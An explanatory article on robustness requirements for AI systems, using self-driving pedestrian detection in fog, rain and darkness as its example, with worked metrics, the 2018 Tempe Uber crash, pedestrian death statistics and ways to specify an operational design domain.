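# Robustness as a standard for AI systems: consistent behaviour across conditions, with self-driving perception as the example

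## What robustness means and how a self-driving car perceives the road

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep its performance within a stated tolerance when its conditions vary within a stated range. Engineers also require it of bridges and aircraft, but it is a particular concern in machine learning, where developers fit a model to examples instead of writing out rules. Such a model can do very well on data that resemble its examples and much worse on data that do not. Self-driving cars are a good example because they have to recognise people, vehicles and obstacles from sensor data, which rain, fog, snow, glare and darkness all change.

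Suppose a car detects a pedestrian in a dark coat crossing the street on a clear afternoon, brakes and stops. Its maker claims that it behaves comparably when the same pedestrian crosses the same street on a wet night. Detecting her from the same distance would not be enough, because the car needs more room to stop on a wet road. At 50 km/h, a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared on dry asphalt needs about 14 metres to stop once the brakes engage. If the wet road allows only 5, it needs about 19 metres. To leave her at no greater risk, the car would have to detect her earlier, drive more slowly in the rain, or combine the two. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) distinguishes systems that are robust because a change leaves them unaffected (invariant), because they switch among fixed strategies (responsive), or because they learn new ones (adaptive). A detector that works as well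 in rain as in sunshine is invariant, and a car that slows down in the rain is responsive.

### The ISO/IEC definition and what it leaves open

Robustness is usually defined as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". This definition comes from *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report on neural networks from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). According to a note in the report, the circumstances include hardware failure as well as changes in the input data. "Performance" here means how well the system does its task, though software engineers normally use the word for speed, according to arc42, a reference site on software quality. A narrower definition from 2010, reproduced in SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, refers to "invalid inputs or stressful environmental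 conditions".

Nobody can test a system under "any circumstances", because a test programme covers finitely many cases and the wet night alone has endless variants (rain rate, street lamps, coat colour, dirt on the lens). Taken literally, the phrase also rules out every system ever built, since none would work with mud over all its sensors. "Maintain its level" doesn't specify how large a drop is acceptable. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, consider requiring that small changes in input cause only small changes in output, but find that this raises the same questions about how small the changes must be, which output matters and which changes count. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reaches a similar view from the perspective of certification. Even when a tester generates disturbances at random, a person has chosen the range they come from.

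ISO/IEC defines robustness but leaves the goals, conditions and pass mark to whoever applies the definition. The assessment procedure in its 2021 report starts with a statement of robustness goals and the metrics for them. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft that ISO/IEC circulated for comment, repeats the definition and requires the organisation to document the domain of use and the disturbances it expects, and to set a threshold before the assessment.

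The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote have set out what that content is, and Tamponi and colleagues build on their account. It has four parts:

- **The target** is the thing that must stay stable. For the pedestrian this could be the share of pedestrians that the detector finds, the distance at which it first finds them, or whether the car stops in time.
- **The modifier** is the thing that changes. Here it is the light and the rain.
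- **The domain** is the range over which the modifier may change, for example from full daylight to an unlit street, and from dry air to heavy rain.
- **The tolerance** is how far the target may move before the system counts as not robust. A maker might allow the share of pedestrians found to fall by five percentage points and no further.

Let *T* be the target under the reference conditions, *T*ₘ the target after setting the modifier to *m*, *D* the domain and *α* the tolerance. The system is robust if the distance between *T* and *T*ₘ is at most *α* for every *m* in *D*.

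Because the definition says "for every", a single failing condition within the domain means the system is not robust over it, however rarely that condition occurs. Suppose the detector works on almost all wet nights but fails when an oncoming headlight reflects off the road surface. If the domain includes that reflection, the detector is not robust over the domain, even though the failure would barely affect an average over a year of driving. The average and the worst-case result are both useful, but they measure different things, and if a requirement does not specify which one it means, the maker can report the more favourable one. "For every" also covers combinations of conditions, since a detector may cope with rain by day and with dry nights but still fail on rainy nights.

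Sources differ slightly on whether robustness comes in degrees. *Algorithmic Robustness* treats it as continuous and relative, while under Freiesleben and Grote's definition a system is either robust or not. The two views are compatible in practice, because the drop in performance is a matter of degree, and whether the system counts as robust depends on how large a drop someone has chosen to tolerate.

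### Why a trained model is exposed to changed conditions

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Such shifts explain the pattern, described by Grote, Genin and Sullivan in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, of models that reach impressive accuracy in training and then fail in deployment. This happens partly because training rewards any regularity that happens to predict the right answer. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the well-known example of a model that learned to predict "cow" from grass. A pedestrian detector could similarly come to depend on the sharp outline of legs against dry, pale asphalt. A shift can also occur when every scene is of a familiar kind. If a tenth of the training images show night scenes and a taxi fleet does half its driving at night, the fleet's overall miss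 rate will differ from the test result. ISO/IEC separates robustness inside the intended domain, which includes rare and awkward cases, from robustness outside it. Heavy rain is inside the domain of a car sold for use in heavy rain, but outside the domain of one restricted to dry weather.

### Accuracy, reliability, safety and attack

Robustness concerns how a system's accuracy changes across conditions. A detector that finds four in ten pedestrians both by day and at night meets any limit on the drop in accuracy, but it is too inaccurate to use in a car. A robustness standard therefore needs to set a minimum accuracy as well as a limit on the drop.

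Reliability is the broader property of working correctly over time under stated conditions, so it also covers worn parts and software crashes. ISO/IEC (2023) treats robustness as one component of reliability. Safety is a property of the whole car and its surroundings. A car with a robust detector is still unsafe if it drives too fast for the road, and a car whose detector fails in snow may be safe if it senses the snow and stops before the failure becomes dangerous.

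The sources also distinguish natural variation, such as rain, fog, snow, glare and darkness, from deliberate attack. An attacker designs a disturbance to mislead the model, such as a patterned patch that makes it misread a scene. The two need different tests, because engineers can record how often heavy rain falls and sample accordingly, but an attacker will look for the worst input and use it every time. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical studies that used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in images. The kidney cancer researchers ran six kinds of attack against their model, while the tuberculosis researchers trained theirs on Chinese chest X-rays and tested it on American ones. Both groups were testing robustness, but a hospital could learn little about one risk from a study of the other. Similarly, a good score against attacks is no evidence that a car copes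 with natural variation.

### From sensor to brake

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a list of objects, with their kinds, positions and movements. It uses up to three kinds of sensor. A camera records colour and texture, which helps to tell a person from a post, but it needs light and measures distance only indirectly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a cloud of points at accurately measured distances, but many cars with driver assistance don't have it. Radar does something similar with radio waves, producing a coarser picture but directly measuring how fast an object is approaching. Bad weather and darkness affect each sensor differently, which is one reason to carry more than one kind.

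The detector, a trained model, processes these data many times a second. For each object it returns a box around the object, a label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A tracker then links the boxes from one moment to the next, so that forty separate boxes become one person walking from left to right at 1.4 metres per second. A prediction step estimates where she will be in the next few seconds. The planning software compares that with the car's own path and, if the two meet, commands the brakes. (Some newer designs train a single network for most of this chain, which makes the intermediate steps harder to measure.)

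Errors in one step affect the later ones. If the detector never finds a pedestrian, there is no track, no prediction and no reason to brake. Later steps can repair small gaps. Once the detector has found her, a tracker can keep following her through a few frames in which the detector misses her.

### Counting found and missed pedestrians

To score a detector, a tester compares its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. The two never match exactly, so the tester needs a rule for what counts as a match. The usual measure is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the hand-drawn box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, an overlap of 0.6. With a common cut-off of 0.5, the pedestrian counts as found. If the predicted box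 were 20 pixels off, the overlap would be 0.33, and the tester would record a miss and a false alarm.

Suppose a set of wet-night images contains five pedestrians and the detector reports six boxes. The table lists the boxes from most to least confident, using made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Recall is the share of real pedestrians found so far, and precision is the share of boxes so far that mark real pedestrians.

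| Confidence score | What is in the box | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | pedestrian | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 0.88 | pedestrian | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 0.71 | reflection in a puddle | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 0.62 | pedestrian | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | signpost | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.33 | pedestrian | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The fifth pedestrian does not appear at all. The confidence threshold is the score below which the system discards a box. At a threshold of 0.5, the system keeps the top four boxes, so recall is 0.60, the miss rate is 0.40 and precision is 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 recovers one more pedestrian but also makes the car brake for a signpost.

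On the clear afternoon, the same detector at the same threshold of 0.5 might find all five and add one false alarm, for a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.83. From afternoon to night, precision then falls by 0.08 and recall by 0.40. With a tolerance of 0.10, the detector is robust in precision but far from robust in recall, even though both are measured on the same data. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the choice between such measures must depend on the consequences of each kind of error. Missing a pedestrian can be fatal, so recall comes first, but precision still matters because a car that brakes for puddles risks being hit from behind.

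Mean average precision, or mAP, does not depend on choosing a single threshold. For each class of object, the tester lowers the threshold gradually, records the precision each time the detector finds another real object, enters zero for any object it never finds, and averages these values. For pedestrians here, the average is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5, or about 0.68. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all classes. If cars score 0.92 and cyclists 0.80, the mAP is 0.80, which is fairly high even though the detector misses two pedestrians in five at its working threshold. Benchmarks differ in their overlap rules and averaging methods, so two mAP figures are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

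All these measures treat the hand-drawn boxes as correct. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) states that "ground truth", the usual name for such labels, need not match the real world. This matters especially at night, when the person labelling the image may not be able to make out the woman in the dark coat either. If so, she is left out of the count, and the measured recall is higher than the true recall.

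Recall also doesn't translate directly into how far a car travels before its tracker accepts a pedestrian. A simple tracker might require three detections in a row, at ten frames a second. With perfect recall this takes 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres. If each frame has an independent 0.6 chance of detecting the pedestrian, the average wait is about nine frames, or nearly 13 metres. Real misses tend to cluster, because a dark coat is still dark in the next frame, so the wait for some pedestrians would be much longer than the average.

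### Driver assistance and automated driving

How much a missed pedestrian matters depends on who is driving. The industry generally uses a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, published by SAE International, an engineering association. Its one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), states that up to Level 2 "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals. Level 1 covers lane centring or adaptive cruise control, and Level 2 covers both at once. These features are driver assistance, and a human remains responsible for watching the road. From Level 3 upwards, you are not driving while the feature is on, and the term is automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 feature, such as one for traffic jams, can still ask the human to take over, but a Level 4 feature, such as a local driverless taxi, cannot ask this.

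The chart lists automatic emergency braking at Level 0 because it does not take over any part of the driving for more than a moment, but a car at any level may have it. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), avoiding crashes is part of what an ADS itself does.

With driver assistance, an attentive driver may still brake for a pedestrian the detector missed, but the driver also sees badly on a wet night, so the human backup is weakest when it is most needed. A driverless taxi has no human backup, so the limit on misses must be stricter. The chart describes Level 5 as driving "everywhere in all conditions", which is as impossible to test as "any circumstances". A Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light its maker designed it for.

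## Why bad weather and darkness make a car miss a pedestrian

If a car's operational design domain includes fog, rain and night, its maker has to know how each can lead to a missed pedestrian. Weather and darkness first remove information from the sensor data, either in the air or on the lens. The detector then produces a low score or a wrong label from the poor image, and the later steps have to use that output.

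### What fog does to a camera image

Fog droplets scatter some of the pedestrian's light out of the camera's line of sight, and they scatter daylight from all around into it. The Koschmieder model describes both effects for each pixel:

image = scene × *t* + airlight × (1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*)

Here "scene" is the brightness the camera would record in clear air, "airlight" is the brightness of the fog itself, *d* is the distance in metres, *β* measures how thick the fog is, and *t* is the fraction of the scene's light that gets through. Airlight adds the same amount of light to everything at a given distance, so the difference in brightness between a pedestrian and a wall just behind her shrinks to *t* times its value in clear air.

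Suppose the visibility is 100 metres. One common convention defines visibility as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, which makes *β* about 0.039 per metre. For a pedestrian 50 metres away, *t* is exp(−0.039 × 50), or about 0.14. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, let her coat be 40, the wall 120 and the fog 200. In clear air the coat and the wall differ by 80 levels. In the fog they become 178 and 189, a difference of 11. At 25 metres the difference would be about 30 levels, but a car at 80 km/h that brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road needs 49 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking based on the fainter image at 50 metres.

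Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 5% of contrast remains, instead of 2%. Under that convention, a visibility of 100 metres gives a *β* of 0.030 per metre, and 22% of the contrast remains at 50 metres. A requirement for "100 metres of visibility" should therefore specify the convention.

Software can partly reverse the effect by subtracting the airlight and dividing by *t*, but with *t* at 0.14 this also multiplies the camera's noise by seven. The model also assumes uniform fog lit by daylight, but at night the car's headlights light up the fog directly in front of it.

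### Glare, darkness, blur and dirt

A low sun or an oncoming headlight can drive some of a camera's pixels to their maximum, so they record only white. Light also reflects inside the lens and brightens neighbouring pixels, which lowers contrast much as airlight does. Car cameras combine short and long exposures to capture a wider range of brightness, but a pedestrian who appears right beside the sun may still not be visible in the image.

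In the dark, a camera collects so little light that noise can hide a pedestrian. Suppose that by day a pixel showing the wall behind a pedestrian collects 10,000 photons, and a pixel showing the pedestrian's coat collects 9,000. Photons arrive at random, and their number varies by roughly its square root, so the difference of 1,000 stands out from noise of about 100. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 100 and 90, and the difference is no larger than the noise. A detector can compensate by combining many pixels, but this works less well for a distant pedestrian, who covers fewer of them. In a camera with about 17 pixels per degree of view, a person 1.7 metres tall is only about 34 pixels high at 50 metres.

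The camera can collect more light by keeping its shutter open longer, but this causes motion blur. During an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, a car turning at 20 degrees per second smears the image by about 12 pixels, while the leg of a pedestrian 20 metres away is only about 6 pixels wide.

Falling rain hides less than fog over short distances, but a wet road reflects oncoming headlights towards the camera and throws the car's own light forwards, away from it. Drops on the lens bend the light and blur whole patches of the image, and dirt blocks them. Unlike a passing raindrop, dirt covers the same part of the view in frame after frame, so the tracker has no good frames with which to bridge the gap. (Whether a car notices that its cameras see poorly is the subject of a US investigation of Tesla.)

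### Lidar and radar

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the share that survives is *t* squared, or about 2% for the pedestrian at 50 metres. Even in clear air, echoes weaken with the square of the distance. With both effects combined, a lidar that can just detect a dark coat at 100 metres on a clear day would miss it beyond about 30 metres in this fog.

Droplets near the car also send light back to the sensor. This backscatter arrives before the echo from the pedestrian and can look like an obstacle a few metres ahead. Snowflakes are large enough to produce separate echoes, which appear as stray points around the car. Software can delete isolated points, but a distant pedestrian may produce only a handful of points, which a strict filter will delete along with the snow.

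Radar works much better in fog because its waves, about 4 millimetres long, are hundreds of times longer than a typical droplet is wide. Heavy rain weakens them somewhat, and wet snow on the radar's cover can block them. The long waves also make the image coarse. A radar antenna 10 centimetres wide produces a beam a little over 2 degrees across, which is about 2 metres wide at 50 metres. A pedestrian beside a parked car can therefore merge with it in the image, especially since a human body reflects far less of the signal than a car.

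Radar can still separate two objects in the same beam if they approach at different speeds. But a pedestrian who stands still approaches at the same speed as a parked car or a lamp post, and one who walks straight across the car's path approaches at nearly that speed. Many driver assistance systems ignore radar echoes from stationary objects so that the car does not brake for every bridge and drain, and as a result they can miss a pedestrian who is standing still. Radar therefore works best as a supplement to sensors that show shape. Engineers disagree about whether a car can do without radar and rely on cameras alone.

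### How the trained model adds to the loss

A person can often make out a pedestrian in a low-contrast image. Whether a detector can do so depends on its training. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* that clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets. Detectors they trained only on such scenes lost accuracy in bad weather and at night.

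Combinations of conditions are rarer still. If one image in ten shows rain, one in four shows night and one in ten shows a pedestrian crossing ahead, and these are independent, then a set of 100,000 images contains about 250 with all three. Training reduces the average error over the whole set, and those 250 images have little effect on that average. Driving images also generally show fewer people than cars. The 12,424 clear-day images on which Mahin and colleagues trained their detectors contain about eight cars for every person.

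A detector trained on few images of wet nights may still draw a box around a pedestrian in a dark coat, but give it a confidence score of 0.35 instead of the 0.8 it would give by day. If the confidence threshold is 0.5, the software discards the box. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) stress in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that such a miss leaves no trace while the car is driving. A false alarm causes a visible slowdown, which an engineer can investigate afterwards.

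Lowering the detection threshold at night reduces misses but can produce many false alarms. When Taylor and colleagues set it low enough to miss only a fifth of objects at night, they got between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. Their detector was trained on everyday photographs, so one trained for driving might do better.

Gaps in detection then break the tracks. A tracker estimates speed from changes in position, and it needs a history of positions to do this well. If each measured position is off by about 10 centimetres and the frames are a tenth of a second apart, the speed calculated from two successive frames is off by about 1.4 metres per second. That is walking pace, so the tracker can't distinguish a walking pedestrian from a standing one. Comparing positions a second apart reduces the error to a tenth of that. Each time the tracker loses the pedestrian and starts again, it has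 only closely spaced positions to compare, so the larger error returns.

The software uses an object's label to predict how it will move. A car or bicycle will probably continue along its lane, whereas a pedestrian may cross it. If the label changes between frames, the predicted path can change too, even when the box is in the right place in every frame.

### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The road had street lighting and was dry, so weather played no part. Uber allowed testing at night, so the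 scene was within the system's operational design domain, and its cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its system reported no sensor failures. Radar picked Herzberg up 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h. The system then kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
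|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

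Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It had several seconds of evidence that something was moving steadily across the road, but kept starting again from a single position. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never labelled the object a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributed to a design that did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

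Testers would have recorded a success from the first sighting onwards if they counted any box around Herzberg as a detection, and a miss every time if they required the right label. Neither method would have shown them that the system discarded her tracking history when it changed her label, which is why the changes were so harmful.

The car had enough room to stop. It was 74 metres from the point of collision 3.9 seconds before impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up, but within those limits a car at this speed stops in about 42 metres. By the time the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision.

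The system then delayed braking for one more second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its system was driving. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 63 km/h.

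The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor handling of safety risks, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber, which already knew the crash in detail, told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

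### Pedestrian deaths by light and weather

*Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in the United States in 2024. Of these, 76% died in the dark, 20% in daylight and the rest at dawn or dusk. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the Governors Highway Safety Association, projects a 7% fall in the states' own counts for 2025, to 6,732 deaths.

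The National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025) covers 57,824 pedestrian deaths from 2010 to 2020 for which both light and weather are known. About 74% happened in clear weather, 15% under cloud and 9% in rain. Of the deaths in rain, 84% happened in the dark, compared with 73% of those in clear weather. Together, these shares mean that about 54% of all the deaths happened on clear nights and 7% on rainy nights. A carmaker that tested only for rain and fog would leave out the conditions in which most pedestrians die.

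These are counts of deaths, and calculating risk per mile also requires the number of miles travelled. Jackson and colleagues put the 2025 rate at 2.03 deaths per billion vehicle miles, but that figure combines all conditions, and they note that there are no good national data on how far people walk. It is still fairly clear that the risk is higher in the dark. If the risk per mile were the same by day and by night, about three-quarters of the relevant travel would have to be in the dark, which is implausible. It is harder to tell how much of the extra risk comes from poor visibility. The share of deaths that occur in the dark is 82% on major urban and rural through-roads (principal arterials) and 55% on local streets, so speed and road design differ as well as light. Alcohol, in the driver or the pedestrian, was involved in 43% of all fatal pedestrian crashes.

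These figures don't show whether rain raises or lowers the risk to pedestrians. If 5% of driving near pedestrians took place in rain, a 9% share of deaths would mean that rain raised the risk, but if 12% did, it would mean that rain lowered it. People probably also walk less in the rain, which complicates the comparison. Deaths in rain could be more likely to occur in darkness partly because of the season, if more of the rain falls in months with long nights. Since humans were driving nearly all of these vehicles, a maker can't use the figures to estimate how often its own detector will miss someone on a wet night.

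## Writing the requirement: conditions, measure and tolerance

To write a robustness requirement, the maker has to list the conditions in measurable terms, choose what to measure in them, and set the worst acceptable result. A promise that a car "works in bad weather" gives a tester nothing to measure, and it leaves out clear nights, when most pedestrian deaths happen.

### The operational design domain

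ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to describe an operational design domain (ODD) and sorts driving conditions into three groups. Scenery covers what does not move, such as junctions and road surfaces. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the car itself, including its speed. The standard applies mainly to Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and it does not specify how to test each attribute or how a car should monitor it while driving.

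*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) points out that these groups classify driving conditions in general. The maker defines the ODD as a subset of those conditions by making statements about them. The ODD can also differ between features of the same car. For example, a car may have a motorway feature for dry weather only and a parking feature that also works in rain. A proposal to UN rule-makers, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, therefore refers to the ODD of "an ADS feature".

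Many of the measurable attributes come from an earlier British specification, by Khastgir (2020), in *PAS 1883:2020*, which fed into the ISO standard. BSI, the British standards body, withdrew it in March 2025, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying ISO 34503. The bands in the 2020 text still show what a measurable attribute looks like:

| Attribute | Unit | Bands |
|---|---|---|
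| Rain | mm/h | light below 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above 100 |
| Snowfall | visibility as a person judges it | light above 1 km, moderate 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
| Fog | meteorological optical range in metres | none |
| Ambient light | lux | day above 2,000, night below 1, "low-ambient" in between |
| Sun | degrees above the horizon, and direction from the car | none |

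The meteorological optical range is the distance over which air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original intensity. Stating a visibility limit this way makes clear which definition of visibility applies. But the measure is for visible light, so an infrared lidar may reach a different distance through the same fog.

Some of these bands are too broad for a test. Heavy rain runs from 7.6 to 50 mm/h, so a maker that "tested in heavy rain" may have tested at either end. A street lit by lamps often measures about 10 lux, which is in the same band as dusk. A maker that tested only above 2,000 lux and below 1 lux would miss ordinary city driving at night.

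The description also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. ASAM, an industry association, offers two in its OpenODD format, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025). In restrictive mode, anything the description leaves out is outside the domain, and in permissive mode it is inside. If a permissive description doesn't mention wildfire smoke, the maker has claimed that the car can drive in it. General terms carry a similar risk. Under Khastgir's specification, a maker that lists a broad attribute also claims every condition within it, so "rain: yes" includes cloudbursts.

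Real descriptions often fall short of these rules. The specification's own example comes from the Capri project, a trial in a London park. Its checklist permits snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", which a tester can't measure. A second version, written in full sentences, omits that limit. It allows rain up to 10 mm/h without giving the interval or area over which to average the rate, although the specification requires both.

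A car may still meet conditions outside its ODD. ISO uses the term "target operational domain" for the conditions where the car will operate. If a city has snow in January and the car's ODD excludes snow, the maker needs a plan for January. ISO warns that no ODD will cover every condition that can occur in a place, so the ODD's boundary has to be objective and the car needs a fallback for when it crosses that boundary.

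### How and where to measure rain

Suppose 5 mm of rain falls in ten minutes and the rest of the hour is dry. The average rate is 30 mm/h over the ten minutes but 5 mm/h over the hour. A car with a limit of 10 mm/h would be outside its domain by the first figure and inside it by the second. The shorter interval is better for perception because a camera has to detect the pedestrian in the rain that is falling at that moment.

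Where the rain is measured also matters, even on a test track with artificial rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at CARISSMA, a German test facility. With the equipment set to 10, 25 and 50 mm/h, the average rates on the ground were about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. A maker that relied on the highest setting would have overstated the rain its car drove through by about 60%.

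The rain was also uneven. With the rain at the same facility set to 10 mm/h, *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) found between 8 and 14 mm/h over the first 80 metres from the sensors and less than 2 mm/h beyond that. For a pedestrian dummy 100 metres away, the last fifth of the line of sight would be almost dry.

Rain falling at the same rate can affect sensors differently, because many small drops scatter light differently from a few large ones. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment in which a lidar detected fewer points on a target as artificial rain increased, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery partly to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops. A requirement should therefore state the measured rain rate, the averaging interval and the place of measurement, and a track test should also record drop sizes.

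### From a phrase to a table

The following table shows how "works in bad weather" might be written as a precise requirement for the example car, which drives itself in a city at up to 50 km/h. The limits are illustrative.

| Attribute | Reference condition | Other levels inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | none | rain up to 2.5 mm/h; 2.5 to 7.6; 7.6 to 25; light snow |
| Visibility in fog | above 1,000 m | 200 to 1,000 m; 100 to 200 m |
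| Ambient light | above 2,000 lux | 1 to 2,000 lux; below 1 lux |
| Glare | none near the pedestrian | low sun or headlights within 10 degrees of her |
| Camera cover | clean | wet or dirty |

The table has 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 180 combinations, and the clear afternoon is one of them. Adding two kinds of clothing and four distances would bring the total to 1,440. A tester who starts from the clear afternoon and changes one attribute at a time covers only 11 of the 180, none of which is a rainy night.

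Fifteen well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of levels at least once, for example moderate rain with darkness. Testing them would reveal any failure that two conditions reliably cause together. A failure caused by a headlight reflecting off a wet road at night takes three conditions, so the tests could still miss it. The maker therefore has to add combinations it knows are dangerous. Khastgir's specification treats all attributes as equally important, but judging by the death figures, dry, dark streets should probably come first.

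Leaving out a combination of conditions also limits what a test can explain. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) uses 1,231 images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian, taken at distances from 4 to 250 metres on a test road in Virginia. The images cover clear daylight, rainy daylight, a rainy night and a rainy night under street lights. Rain fell at 64 mm/h in all three rainy conditions. Because there are no images from a clear night, testers can measure the effect of darkness when it is raining but can't isolate how rain affects perception at night.

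### Three forms of requirement

A retention rule requires the system to keep a set share of its clear-weather performance. Mahin and colleagues measure this share with the Weather Robustness Index, which is the average mAP in fog, rain, snow and night divided by the mAP in clear weather. They call a value of 0.90 or more highly robust, 0.80 to 0.89 moderately robust, 0.70 to 0.79 moderately weak, and anything lower weak.

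A retention rule is useful because it measures robustness directly. It reveals when a detector depends on good light, and it lets a maker compare the effects of weather across datasets of different difficulty. But used alone, it can pass a detector that performs poorly in all weather, and it can make a serious loss look small. If recall falls from 99% to 90%, the detector keeps 91% of its recall but misses ten times as many pedestrians.

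An absolute floor is a minimum score that the system must reach in every condition. This is closer to what matters for the pedestrian, who gains nothing from the car seeing better in sunshine. But the maker has to justify the number, and can do so by working back from the outcome.

Suppose a pedestrian comes into view 50 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h on a wet road. The car needs 19 metres to stop, plus say 4 metres while the brakes build up, so it has to start tracking her within the first 27 metres. At ten frames a second, that is about 19 frames. If the tracker needs three detections in a row and each frame is independent, a recall of 0.6 leaves about one pedestrian in 12 untracked by then. A recall of 0.8 leaves one in 600, and 0.9 leaves one in 49,000. Real misses cluster, so the true figures would be worse. A maker can avoid assuming independence by setting a minimum for the share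 of pedestrians that the car tracks in time to stop.

An equal-risk rule lets perception get worse as long as the car changes its behaviour enough to keep the pedestrian's risk the same. Khastgir's specification gives the example of a system limited to 70 mph without rain and 40 mph in rain. Of the three forms, the equal-risk rule best fits the car's purpose, because it doesn't require a camera to see as far in fog as in clear air.

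It is also the hardest to test, because the risk depends on the brakes, the road and the car's ability to sense rain, as well as on the detector. Like a retention rule, it is relative, so a car that is dangerous on clear days can meet it by being equally dangerous in rain. It therefore needs an outside benchmark, such as a competent and careful human driver.

### Applying the rules to two detectors

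Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear-day images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC, a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Two of them show how much the choice of rule matters: Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, and YOLO11m, which does both in one pass. The scores are mAP50, or mAP with an overlap cut-off of 0.5. The first, fifth and sixth lines of the table use the study's results directly, and the others are calculated from its figures.

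| Rule | Faster R-CNN | YOLO11m |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 80% of the clear score, averaged over all classes and conditions | 80.4%, pass | 74.7%, fail |
| The same, but no condition counts for more than 100% | 78.6%, fail | 74.5%, fail |
| Keep 80% for pedestrians, averaged over conditions | 82.4%, pass | 80.4%, pass |
| Keep 80% for pedestrians at night | 63.1%, fail | 65.4%, fail |
| Reach an mAP50 of 0.40 for pedestrians at night | 0.312, fail | 0.418, pass |
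| Reach a recall of 0.38 for pedestrians at night | 0.390, pass | 0.362, fail |

Faster R-CNN passes the first rule and YOLO11m fails it, even though YOLO11m has the higher average score in clear weather and in each of the four other conditions. YOLO11m fails because the rule compares its other scores with its own clear-weather score, which is higher, at 0.682. If that score fell to 0.636 and nothing else changed, YOLO11m would pass. A maker could therefore meet the rule by making its detector worse in clear weather. The same flaw makes DETR, the weakest of the five detectors, look better than it is. DETR keeps 99% of its pedestrian score in snow because its score in clear weather is only 0.187.

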